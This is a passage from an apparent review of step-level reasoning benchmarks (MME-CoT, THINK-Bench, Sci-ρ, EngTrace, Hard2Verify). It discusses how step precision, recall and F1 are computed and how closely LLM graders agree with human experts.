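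CaSE scores relevance and coherence in addition to correctness. A step is *relevant* if it is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. This definition is stricter than MME-CoT's. A step is *coherent* if it follows logically from the steps before it. Judging coherence apart from correctness separates the two readings of the tank problem. Steps 2 to 4 are incorrect but coherent, because each follows from the wrong figure of 130 litres. In the ball problem, the remark about momentum is correct and coherent but not relevant.

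To test the method, Do and colleagues took 100 model solutions to school arithmetic problems and 100 to harder mathematics problems. Half the solutions in each set contained an error. Three mathematics education experts labelled every step for relevance and coherence, and the correctness labels came from earlier datasets. Seven language models then graded the steps, once with CaSE and once with a best-of-eight method in which they could see the whole solution.

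CaSE brought the grades closer to the human labels, mainly for correctness. On the harder problems, GPT-4o's agreement on correctness rose from 82.1% to 92.2%, while its agreement hardly changed on relevance (87.0% to 87.3%) and coherence (83.8% to 83.6%). Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, improved from 59.2% to 85.6% on the correctness of the arithmetic solutions. Removing hindsight may not explain all of this improvement, because CaSE also has the grader focus on one step at a time. Do and colleagues found smaller overall gains for stronger graders, so the best models of late 2026 may gain less.

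The high agreement on relevance and coherence overstates how well the grader judges them. Most steps have both properties, so a grader that accepted every step would also agree with the experts most of the time. Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving equal weight to accepted and rejected steps. By this measure, relevance and coherence are harder to judge than correctness. On the harder problems, GPT-4o with CaSE had a macro-F1 of 0.82 for correctness, but only 0.71 for relevance and 0.70 for coherence.

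Relevance and coherence seem to carry information that correctness lacks. Among the arithmetic solutions with at least one wrong step, 52% of those that were relevant and coherent throughout still reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the others. The comparison covers only about 50 solutions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction is plausible, because a model that stays on the problem and builds on its earlier steps is more likely to recover from a mistake, or to make one that doesn't affect the result.

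Hiding the later steps also has drawbacks. The grader marks an error even if the model corrects it two lines later, which is appropriate when the aim is to find every error but harsh on exploratory reasoning. It also can't tell whether a step will turn out to be useful. When QVQ started to calculate AC, the length could still have been needed, and only the rest of the solution shows that it wasn't.

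Judging steps separately also takes more computation. For a solution with 50 steps of equal length, the grader reads each step together with everything before it, so it reads the equivalent of 1,275 steps instead of 50, unless the provider can reuse text the grader has already processed. A benchmark could limit these problems by hiding later steps only when the grader judges correctness and coherence, and showing it the whole solution once to judge relevance.

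## Combining the two scores, and what they have shown about models

Precision and recall can rank two models in opposite orders. In MME-CoT, for example, Kimi k1.5 has higher precision than GPT-4o but lower recall. MME-CoT and Sci-ρ combine the two scores into F1 to rank models on one scale, but they average F1 over problems differently.

### Two ways to average F1

MME-CoT's figures fit a method that averages precision and recall over all problems first, and then combines the two averages. Jiang and colleagues report an average precision of 85.4% and an average recall of 51.2% for GPT-4o, which gives:

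F1 = 2 × 85.4 × 51.2 ÷ (85.4 + 51.2) = 64.0

This matches the F1 they publish. Azmi and colleagues instead calculate F1 for each problem and then average the results. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 has a precision of 91.1%, a recall of 87.8% and a published F1 of 88.0%. Calculating F1 directly from that precision and recall would have given 89.4%.

Averaging the F1 scores of individual problems never gives a higher figure than computing F1 from average precision and average recall, because a strength on one problem can't make up for a weakness on another. Suppose a model has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 on one problem, and the reverse on the next. Its F1 is 0.33 on both, so its average F1 is 0.33. But its average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

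The choice of method matters most for models with uneven solutions. In physics, averaging problem by problem lowers GPT-5.4's score by only 1.1 points but lowers the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, by 5.7, which widens the gap between them from 36 to 41 points. Sci-ρ's method is better for measuring how often a single solution is both sound and complete.

*LlamaV-o1* (Thawakar et al., 2025) uses ratings instead of ratios. A grader rates each solution from 1 to 10 on attributes such as faithfulness, redundancy and missing steps, and the score is the average. With an ordinary average, high ratings can hide a serious weakness. A solution rated 9 for faithfulness, 9 for avoiding redundancy and 3 for completeness averages 7 out of 10, while a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 give an F1 of only 0.45. A ratio is also easier to check, because a recall of 3/5 means there are two specific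 steps that the grader didn't find. Ratings can cover qualities that are hard to count, such as common sense, but it is less clear how a solution would have to change to move from 6 to 7.

### Worst-case F1

Azmi and colleagues take the lowest F1 among a template's ten variants and average these minimums over all N templates:

Worst-case F1 = (lowest F1 on template 1 + … + lowest F1 on template N) ÷ N

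If a model has an F1 of 1.0 on nine variants of a template and 0.4 on the tenth, its average F1 on that template is 0.94, but its worst-case F1 is 0.4.

GPT-5.4's F1 falls by 13.0 to 20.8 points in the worst case, depending on the subject, and the drop is similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the same solutions. In mathematics, GPT-5.4's F1 falls from 88.0% to 67.8%. The F1 scores of the four weaker models that Azmi and colleagues graded fall by 20.9 to 36.9 points. The biology results are the least certain because they come from only 23 templates.

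Some of the drop would occur even if changing the numbers made no difference to the model. Azmi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness, so it might solve the same question well once and badly the next time. Grading mistakes also affect a minimum more than an average. Suppose every solution is perfect, but in 5% of them the grader wrongly marks one of five reference steps as missing. Average F1 would fall by only about 0.6 points. But 40% of templates would have at least one such mistake among their ten variants, so worst-case F1 would fall by about 4.5 points.

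GPT-5.4's wrong answers are concentrated in certain templates. It answers 90.3% of the mathematics problems correctly. If its errors fell on variants at random, it would get all ten variants right on about 36% of templates, but it does so on 72.4%. In the 52 failed templates that Azmi and colleagues inspected by hand, 63.5% of the errors came from misreading the figure.

### MME-CoT: sound steps, low recall

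Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025, all far behind the models of late 2026. The table shows six of the 14, with all figures in per cent. The last column is the share of reasoning questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | 92.0 | 49.3 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 40.6 |
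| QVQ-72B | 80.2 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| Virgo-72B | 79.5 | 49.2 | 60.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3 | 44.2 | 56.2 | 38.6 |
| Mulberry | 59.1 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 18.6 |

In MME-CoT, precision is higher than recall for all 14 models, by 27 to 43 points. The grader accepted most of what these models wrote, but even the best of them reached only about half of the reference steps. The rules probably account for part of this gap, because they are strict about matching a reference step and fairly lenient about accepting an unlisted one. In Sci-ρ, GPT-5.4's precision and recall are within about six points of each other in every subject, and Gemma-3-4B has higher recall than precision in four of the five subjects.

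High precision did not guarantee a correct answer. The grader accepted 85.4% of GPT-4o's steps, but GPT-4o got only 40.6% of the answers right. A solution with eight steps can reach the wrong answer because of one mistake and still have a precision of 7/8.

Kimi k1.5 has the highest F1, but it leads GPT-4o by only 0.2 points. Jiang and colleagues had limited access to Kimi and tested it on 115 reasoning questions instead of 837, so the two models are effectively tied.

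The effect of training a model to reflect is clearer. QVQ-72B, a version of Qwen2-VL-72B with this training, has an F1 5.8 points higher, mostly because of better recall, but its answer accuracy is only 2.4 points higher. The training seems to have improved the written reasoning more than the answers, although a model that writes more also has more chances to state a reference step.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that long reasoning doesn't necessarily cover the key steps. QVQ and Virgo, which both reason at length, have higher accuracy than GPT-4o but lower recall, which suggests that they sometimes reach the answer without stating the steps in between. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The largest differences are 2.0 points in recall and 1.2 points in accuracy, while the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.7 points. GPT-4o also drafted the reference steps, so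 they may follow its way of solving a problem.

The models' F1 scores differ more on some kinds of question than they do overall. On logic problems, QVQ's F1 is 44.6% and GPT-4o's is 27.2%. On questions about text in images, GPT-4o scores higher, with 83.3% to QVQ's 76.9%.

### THINK-Bench: simple and difficult questions

Li and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models from the first half of 2025 on roughly equal numbers of simple and difficult questions. They report recall and precision separately and don't calculate F1. These are the results for five of the models, in per cent:

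| Model | Recall, simple | Recall, difficult | Precision, simple | Precision, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.9 | 78.7 | 95.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 95.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.5 | 74.1 | 92.9 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-Plus | 90.0 | 70.7 | 94.9 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.7 | 38.4 | 69.4 | 49.8 |

Both scores fall by similar amounts on difficult questions. Across these five models and three others, recall falls by 14 to 19 points and precision by 13 to 20. These ranges leave out the remaining three models, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, because their labels appear to have been switched between two of the published tables. The models also write much more on difficult questions. Qwen3-235B's average rises from 2,819 tokens to 7,129, but its recall still falls.

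The drop on difficult questions probably comes from both worse reasoning and faults in the reference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more likely to have written false or incomplete reference steps for those questions.

### EngTrace: near-ties on answers

Gull and colleagues tested eleven models in 2026, nine of them released that year. The top five scored between 0.969 and 0.988 on final answers, and only three of the ten pairs among them differed significantly. If the models' reasoning varies more than their answers do, a step-level benchmark should show it.

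EngTrace reports recall but no step precision or F1. Its nearest equivalent to precision is a software check that recalculates every line of arithmetic it can parse. For example, the check flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the result should be 0.95263.

Every pair of models that differs significantly on recall also differs significantly on final answers. Of the 55 pairs among the eleven models, 36 differ significantly on final answers and 15 on recall.

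The arithmetic check finds such differences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 score almost the same on answers (0.988 and 0.987), but the check flags 0.6% of DeepSeek's correct solutions and 14.3% of Claude's. The amount of arithmetic each model shows can't explain the whole difference, because GLM-5.3 shows slightly more calculations per response than Claude (5.7 against 5.3), yet the check flags only 1.8% of its correct solutions. An expert read 189 flags across the models and confirmed 171 as real slips. Since the final answers were still correct, these slips matter mainly to someone who wants to use the intermediate values.

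Repeating a problem with new numbers also separates models with similar answer scores, without step grading. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini have answer scores of 0.972 and 0.969, but GLM-5.3-Flash solved all 15 versions of 85.3% of the templates, compared with 72.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

Recall is more informative about wrong answers, which all score zero when graded against an answer key. The wrong solutions of the four weakest models still contain 46% to 59% of the milestones, far more than coincidence would explain. Between 15% and 25% of these solutions reach every milestone, so they fail at the very end or in something the milestones don't cover.

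Expert readings support the idea that many wrong solutions are largely sound. Three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and named the most fundamental error. For 87 of the answers, at least two of the three chose a calculation error, meaning that the set-up and the formula were right. On easy problems, the engineers named a calculation error in 88% of individual readings and a wrong formula or principle in 3%. On advanced problems, the shares were 57% and 28%.

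### What the correlation between precision and recall means

Azmi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.959 between precision and recall, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They conclude that both scores mostly reflect one general ability to reason correctly. On this reading, a capable model states the necessary steps and gets them right, while a weak one does neither. There is little sign that some models trade one score for the other by writing too much or too little.

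A second interpretation is that both scores reflect the grader's overall impression of the solution. GPT-5.4 makes the two judgements in separate calls, but it reads the same solution and reference each time. A correct final answer may make it more likely both to find the reference steps and to accept the model's steps. A confused or badly written solution could similarly lower both scores.

The scoring rules also allow one mistake to lower both scores. In the tank problem, a single wrong product makes all four intermediate values false. If the reference lists those four values, recall and precision both fall to zero, even with a perfect grader.

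The choice of models probably strengthens the correlation too. The 0.959 comes from 25 pairs of averages, one for each of five models in each of five subjects, and Azmi and colleagues picked the models to cover a wide range of performance. Almost any measure of ability would rank GPT-5.4 above Gemma-3-4B. MME-CoT's 14 models also cover a wide range, and their precision and recall correlate at 0.93. Neither figure shows whether a model's more complete solutions are also its more accurate ones.

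Both readings are probably partly right. One way to separate them would be to remove the final answer from the solution and have different models grade recall and precision. Another would be to measure recall with software, as EngTrace mostly does, so that an overall impression of the solution can't affect the score.

### Whether step scores add to answer accuracy

Step scores add little to answer accuracy when ranking models of very different ability. In Sci-ρ, F1 and English-language answer accuracy correlate at about 0.97 over the same 25 combinations of model and subject, as closely as precision and recall do. The correlation is the same across MME-CoT's 14 models. GPT-5.4's worst-case drop in Sci-ρ is also similar on both measures (in mathematics, 20.2 points for F1 and 17.9 for accuracy).

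The two scores are less closely related in EngTrace. Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.709 between the ranking by answer score and the ranking by recall (95% interval 0.345 to 0.818). The two scores can also improve by different amounts. When Gull and colleagues switched on reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, its answer score rose by 0.070 but its recall by only 0.008. GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.118 in answer score and 0.058 in recall. A plausible explanation is that Gemma already produced the right steps without reasoning switched on, and that reasoning mainly made its calculations more accurate.

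Even for a single solution, the answer can be a very good guide to the reasoning. Gull and colleagues had experts judge whether the reasoning was sound in 300 engineering solutions from five other models. Given one sound and one unsound solution, choosing the one with the correct answer would identify the sound one about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Some solutions with correct answers contained errors, but 175 of their 178 incorrect steps were calculation slips. On textbook engineering problems, then, few right answers rest on a wrong principle. However, the experts could see the answers, which may have influenced their judgement of the reasoning.

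In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps predict if an answer is right when no answer key is available. Their benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 cases from eight datasets, with solutions by models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Each case has five solutions to the same question, and the most common answer counts as the model's answer.

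The simplest test is to trust an answer when most of the five solutions agree on it. Xu and colleagues add a second measure, which uses a smaller language model to estimate how far the five chains of reasoning support or contradict each other. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and the final score is their average. For example, if four of the five solutions agree, the first measure is 0.6. If the chains contradict each other badly enough to make the second measure −0.8, the final score is −0.1. For most of the open-ended tasks, a score below zero predicts a wrong answer.

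In one case, four solutions gave an actor's nationality as American and one correctly gave it as Canadian. The reasoning chains contained conflicting information about who the actor was, and the combined score correctly predicted that the majority answer was wrong.

Adding the reasoning raised the F1 for detecting wrong answers (not step F1) by an average of 5.1 points. The gain ranged from 2.3 points on questions about dialogue in plays to 9.8 on questions that combine facts from several documents, and was 3.5 to 4.2 on mathematics. A measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold rose by 3.0 points. So the reasoning contains information that the answers alone don't, at least for these older models. But R2PE has no reference steps, and it doesn't test what step scores add once the correct answer is known.

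In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (February 2026), Zheng, Zhai and colleagues make the stronger claim that answer scores can overestimate how robust a model's reasoning is. Their benchmark has 150 mathematics problems, each with a list of two to ten necessary steps. Among the 14 models they tested, the best answer score was 5.8 out of 10. The best combined score, which also counts the reasoning, was 5.14, and the average combined score was 4.36.

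These numbers don't establish the claim. The 5.8 is the best model's score and the 4.36 is an average over models, so the fairer comparison is between the two best scores, 5.8 and 5.14. The combined score is also partly an answer score:

Combined score = 0.7 × process score + 0.3 × answer score

The process score starts as the share of valid steps, multiplied by ten. Zheng and colleagues then subtract one penalty if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference, and another for the first error, which is larger the earlier the error comes. A flawless solution with twice as many steps as the reference therefore loses marks, even though they say that models may write longer reasoning. The early-error penalty is easier to defend, since an early mistake usually affects more of the later steps. Because the score includes both penalties, a process score below the answer score could reflect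 length as well as bad reasoning.

Step scores are most useful for finding out why a model fails, or whether its intermediate values are safe to use. For choosing between two models on problems with reliable answer keys, spending the same budget on more questions or more variants of each question will often work better.

### Why scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable

GPT-4o had a recall of 51.2% in MME-CoT, and Qwen3-235B had 85.8% in THINK-Bench. We can't conclude from this that Qwen3 states more of the necessary steps, because the questions differ in difficulty, only MME-CoT's involve images, and the two benchmarks use different kinds of reference lists, graders and matching rules.

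Recall and answer accuracy are on different scales. GPT-4o's recall is 11 points higher than its accuracy in MME-CoT, while Qwen3-235B's is 9 points lower in THINK-Bench. A model can earn recall on hard questions for the early steps of many solutions it never finishes, and it can answer easier questions with long reference lists correctly while skipping listed steps.

F1 inherits all of these differences, along with those in how each benchmark counts steps for precision, and adds the choice of averaging method.

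The scales also cannot be compared through a shared model, because the main tables of step scores for MME-CoT, THINK-Bench, Sci-ρ and EngTrace have no model in common. Measuring how much of a gap in scores between benchmarks comes from their rules would require grading the same solutions under each benchmark's rules, with the same grader and reference steps.

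## How often the grader agrees with human experts

Step recall and step precision are only as accurate as the grader's labels. To test a grader, researchers compare its labels with experts' labels for the same steps in a set of solutions. The comparison gives two error rates, and for most graders one is much lower than the other.

### Sensitivity and specificity

The grader's *sensitivity* is the probability that it accepts a step it should accept, and its *specificity* is the probability that it rejects a step it should reject. For recall, the grader should accept a reference step if the model's solution reaches that step. For precision, it should accept a model step if the step is sound.

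Raw agreement, the share of steps on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict, mixes the two rates. Most steps in a good model's solutions are sound, so raw agreement depends mainly on sensitivity. Suppose that experts label 1,000 steps and find 900 sound and 100 false, and that two graders label the same steps:

| | Sound steps accepted | False steps rejected | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
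| Grader A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Grader B | 810 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 89% |

Grader A accepts everything, so it finds no errors. Grader B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, yet its raw agreement is lower than Grader A's.

Percent agreement and macro-F1, which gives accepted and rejected steps equal weight, can rank real graders differently. When Do and colleagues showed graders whole solutions to school arithmetic problems, Phi-3.5-mini agreed with the experts on the relevance of 89.6% of steps, and Qwen2.5-7B on 80.5%. But Phi had the lower macro-F1, 0.523 compared with 0.599 for Qwen.

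### EngTrace's expert study

Gull and colleagues tested EngTrace's checks on 300 solutions. Five models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) each solved 60 problems, four from each of 15 templates. None of the five is among the eleven models the benchmark ranks. The sample is harder to grade than the full benchmark because it favours unusual kinds of answer. Only 3 of the 15 templates ask for a single number, compared with 89 of all 150.

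Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled every step of each solution as correct, correct by another route, incorrect, or not a claim. They also labelled every milestone, the final answer, and the soundness of the reasoning. Afterwards they wrote a reason for each of their 1,042 "incorrect" labels, and a blind final round settled 255 steps on which they had disagreed.

The software alone found 92.4% of the milestones that the experts credited, and the experts agreed with 92.7% of its matches, for an F1 of 0.926. With MiMo-V2.5-Pro judging the milestones that the software had missed, these figures were 98.9% and 93.0%, for an F1 of 0.958. The two F1 scores come from different runs, and in the run that produced 0.958, the software alone had an F1 of 0.921, so the grader added 0.037. These scores may all be slightly too high, because Gull and colleagues used the same 300 solutions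 to choose the settings of their checks.

The F1 of 0.958 doesn't count the milestones that a check correctly marks as missing, so it can be high even if the check gives credit too easily. The study has 1,245 milestones, of which the software left 294 to the grader. Together with the published rates, these counts imply that the experts credited roughly 77% of all milestones. A check that credited every milestone would therefore have an F1 of about 0.87. By the same rough calculation, the software and the grader together have a sensitivity of 99% but a specificity of only about 75%, which means they credited around a quarter of the milestones that a solution didn't reach.

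Experts also read a sample of MiMo's rulings on the eleven ranked models, with two experts reading each ruling. They agreed with MiMo in 83 of 98 readings where it ruled that the solution reached a milestone, and in 75 of 96 where it ruled that the milestone was missing. These error rates are higher than those for the whole procedure because MiMo only receives the milestones that the software can't find. The errors have little effect on the scores because MiMo's rulings raise a model's average recall by at most 0.045. If 15% of that credit is wrong, the model gains less than 0.01 from the errors.

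The final-answer check, which doesn't use a language model, agreed with the experts on 93.0% of the 300 solutions when the experts could call an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. Leaving out the answers they called partly correct raises the agreement to 98.6%.

### False steps behind right answers

The results are much worse for finding incorrect steps. EngTrace first uses software to recalculate the arithmetic, and MiMo then judges the remaining steps using the question and the reference steps. Across all solutions, these two checks found 60% of the steps that the experts had marked as incorrect. In solutions with a correct answer, they found only 36%.

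The second figure is probably a little too low because it uses arithmetic flags recorded when Gull and colleagues first scored the study. The benchmark's current arithmetic check finds 42.7% of these steps by itself, and adding a second check can't reduce that share. The two checks together still find fewer than half of the steps.

MiMo contributed very little to this result. In solutions with a correct answer, the experts marked 178 steps as incorrect. MiMo flagged 15 steps in these solutions that the arithmetic check had passed, and seven of them were wrong. MiMo seems to have been more useful when the answer was wrong, because a step that leads to a wrong answer often has a value that conflicts with the reference.

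Nearly all of the 178 steps were calculation slips, so they couldn't show whether graders notice a wrong principle. Gull and colleagues therefore planted one error in each of 120 clean solutions. In 60 they changed one digit of an intermediate value. In the other 60 they misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any number. Four graders judged each altered step and, separately, the original version of the same step:

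| Grader | Changed digits caught | Misstated rules caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

None of the graders flagged an original step, so their sensitivity was close to 100%. Their specificity was 72% to 87% for changed digits but only 13% to 37% for misstated rules. MiMo has a smaller total for misstated rules because some of its calls returned no reply.

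The graders may have noticed more errors than the table shows, because they could also label a step "Other", a category for steps that are nonsensical, irrelevant or badly formatted. Counting those labels as detections raises the best result for misstated rules to 33 of 60, which still leaves almost half undetected.

The prompt for this test includes the reference steps. In the problem about water flowing in a channel, the altered solution gave the hydraulic radius as P/A instead of A/P. GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 flagged the step, but MiMo accepted it. Yeadon and colleagues' physics study did not settle whether a full list of reference steps would help graders find false steps in solutions with right answers. In EngTrace, the graders had such a list and still missed most of the misstated rules. They may have compared the numbers, which were correct, and paid less attention to the formulas.

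Other designs did no better. When Gull and colleagues tried matching whole steps, each language model on their panel accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it judged, excluding those in Llama's solutions. They also tested three process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps. Within correct answers, about three in four of the best one's flags were false alarms.

### Finding a value and noticing an error

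Together, these results suggest that finding a stated value is much easier for a grader than noticing a false step. The grader is given the value to look for, but it has to work out what a false step should have said. If so, recall scores are generally more trustworthy than precision scores.

EngTrace's comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because a misstated rule with correct numbers is especially hard to spot. Error-detection benchmarks are a useful further test because they contain errors that models made on their own. The grader works without a reference, so these benchmarks measure only error detection, the harder of the two abilities.

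*ProcessBench* (2024), the earlier baseline, tests whether a grader can find the first false step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and most have a short final answer. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of error-free solutions that the grader passes and the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first false step.

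*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, spending an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and found 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect.

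Graders that had done well on *ProcessBench* did badly here. Llama-3.3-70B's score for identifying the first false step fell from 58.0 to 2.5. It passed 97.6% of the clean solutions but identified the first false step in only 1.3% of the flawed ones. The score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 to 37.3.

Pandit and colleagues also had graders judge every step. These are the results for seven of the 29 they tested, in per cent:

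| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.9 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 |

All seven graders accept most correct steps, but the good ones reject more of the false steps than the bad ones do. Accepting false steps inflates a precision score. With GPT-4.1's error rates, a solution with no false steps would score about 98% on average, and one in which half the steps are false would score about 92%. Researchers who know a grader's error rates can partly correct for them, but the correction is unreliable when the grader barely distinguishes true steps from false ones.

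The specificity figures count some failures more than once. Under the benchmark's rules, any step that relies on an earlier error is also incorrect, and a flawed solution has about five incorrect steps on average. A grader that misses the first error will probably accept the steps that rely on it.

Many of the errors graders miss are gaps in the argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. The grader Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted both steps. Such gaps are harder to catch than mistakes in a written calculation because the grader has to detect that something is missing.

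It is also easier to tell that a solution is flawed than to find the first error. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for checking proofs, reports these abilities separately, as binary accuracy (whether the proof is valid) and exact accuracy (which step fails first). When GPT-5 judged every step on Hard2Verify, it flagged at least one step in 94% of the flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the true first error in only about 68%. Precision depends on the verdicts for individual steps, so a grader's success at spotting flawed solutions overstates how well it can score precision.

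GPT-5 rejected 79% of the false steps in olympiad proofs but only a third of the misstated rules in EngTrace, which covers textbook engineering. This is probably because an error in a proof usually damages later steps, giving the grader several chances to notice it, while EngTrace's misstated rules didn't change any numbers. The difficulty of the subject may matter less than whether the error affects the rest of the solution.

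### How current graders do

The graders in the Hard2Verify table date from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger at mathematics and probably have higher specificity on these problems too. However, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) and *Reasoning Jury* both tested new methods on the benchmark in mid-2026, which suggests that scores on it still had room to improve.

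Other results from 2026 show that graders have improved but still make errors. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 was much better than the average grader at telling flawed solutions from clean ones. But Grok 4.6, also from 2026, missed most of the misstated rules in EngTrace.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that checks proofs one step at a time. It failed on some flawed proofs that presented false mathematical claims in a rigorous style. The paper attributes these failures to a lack of specialised knowledge rather than poor logic. The underlying model didn't know some properties of mathematical objects that experts in specialised fields take for granted and never write down, so the agent could miss a false premise even when it checked each inference carefully.

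### Questions the grader can't answer

This problem also occurs outside research mathematics. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) compared graders' verdicts with human labels of whether models' answers were correct. One question was to compare the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership interests. Without a correct reference answer, graders agreed with experts mainly on questions the graders could answer themselves.

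A grader that can't solve a problem can judge a solution by little except how plausible it looks, and current models write plausible solutions even when they are wrong. High average agreement with human experts can hide this weakness. If a grader can solve 80% of the problems, its good results on those will dominate the average, even though it may be close to guessing on the rest. The rest are also likely to be the hardest problems, where the tested models make the most mistakes and the grader matters most.

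The results on Hard2Verify fit this pattern, since the graders rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues also found some reason for optimism when GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded their own solutions. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But if 60% of a model's steps are correct, a grader that accepts every step will also agree with the experts on 60% of them. Doing better than that shows that a grader finds some errors, but not that it can grade problems well beyond its ability to solve.

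A grader with a correct reference has less need to solve the problem itself. EngTrace relies on this for its recall score, giving MiMo the correct value of each milestone it looks for.

An error in the reference steps is likely to do the most harm on problems the grader can't solve itself, because there it needs the reference most and has no other way to detect the error. It may catch the error on problems it can solve. Even a strong grader can't solve every problem, so using one doesn't fully make up for unchecked reference steps.

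Giving a grader reference steps can reduce its agreement with people, even when the steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields score 2,100 solutions, 14 for each of 150 problems. They compared these scores with those of a grader given the list of necessary steps and a grader given only the correct final answer. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.436 with the list of steps and 0.608 with only the answer.

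Zheng and colleagues suggest that the grader with the list was less likely to accept valid routes that differed from it. This is surprising, because the annotators' own marking scheme gave up to 7 of its 10 points for covering the listed steps. The annotators may have applied the list more flexibly than the grader did. Some of the listed steps are also quite vague. For a puzzle that asks for the highest-scoring way to make 6 from six given numbers, the first listed step is to reformulate the task as a problem of selecting operations. A solution can do this without stating it, so a strict grader might mark the step as missing.

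This result doesn't contradict the finding in *No Free Labels*. Zheng and colleagues compared a grader given the correct answer with one given a list of steps, so both had a reference. Applying a general description of what a solver should do takes much more judgement than checking against a correct value.

### How far experts agree with one another

Experts' labels also contain errors and judgement calls, which limit how precisely anyone can measure a grader. Gull and colleagues measured agreement between their three experts with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of agreement beyond chance to more than two people:

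- Final answers: 0.966
- Milestones: 0.880
- Individual steps: 0.781

Like the graders, the experts agree more about whether a solution contains a result than about whether a step is sound. When they relabelled some of the solutions without seeing their earlier labels, their agreement with themselves was 0.828 on a similar scale. Much of the disagreement about steps may therefore come from individual experts being inconsistent rather than from settled differences of opinion.

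Experts agree more when they have a clear procedure. In EngTrace's study of 137 wrong answers, the experts worked through a fixed list of questions, starting with the most fundamental kind of error, and stopped at the first "yes". Kappa for the resulting error categories was 0.912.

Kappa can be low even when experts usually agree. When three electrical engineers reviewed their branch's 30 templates, they all gave the same verdict on 27 of them, yet kappa was only 0.365. They had approved nearly everything, so they would have agreed on most templates by chance. Gwet's AC1, a measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, gave 0.926. When most steps are sound, raw agreement overstates how good a grader is, and kappa can understate how consistent experts are. Publishing the counts of accepted and rejected steps avoids both problems.

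After an initial annotation, Hard2Verify put each solution through three rounds of review to resolve disagreements. Each review took 63 minutes on average. This probably removed many mistakes, but a reviewer who checks existing labels may be more likely to accept them than someone labeling from scratch, so the final agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent labels. The annotators could also use language models for help, and may have missed some of the same errors those models miss.

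### Evidence about other benchmarks' graders

EngTrace reports agreement with people for milestones, steps and final answers, while Zheng and colleagues report it for whole solutions. They compared several graders with the annotators and chose Gemini 3 Pro, whose scores correlated most strongly with the annotators', at 0.64.

A correlation of 0.64 means that the grader's scores account for about 41% of the variation in the human scores. Some of the remaining variation arises because the annotators' scores included up to three points for the final answer and the grader's process scores did not. A grader that gave every solution two points more than the annotators did would still correlate perfectly with them, so a correlation can't show whether the grader is consistently too lenient. Sensitivity and specificity for individual steps would be more useful.

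For Sci-ρ, Azmi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro regrade solutions that GPT-5.4 had graded. This shows whether the results depend on the choice of grader. It can't replace a comparison with people, because two language models can agree when they overlook the same errors.

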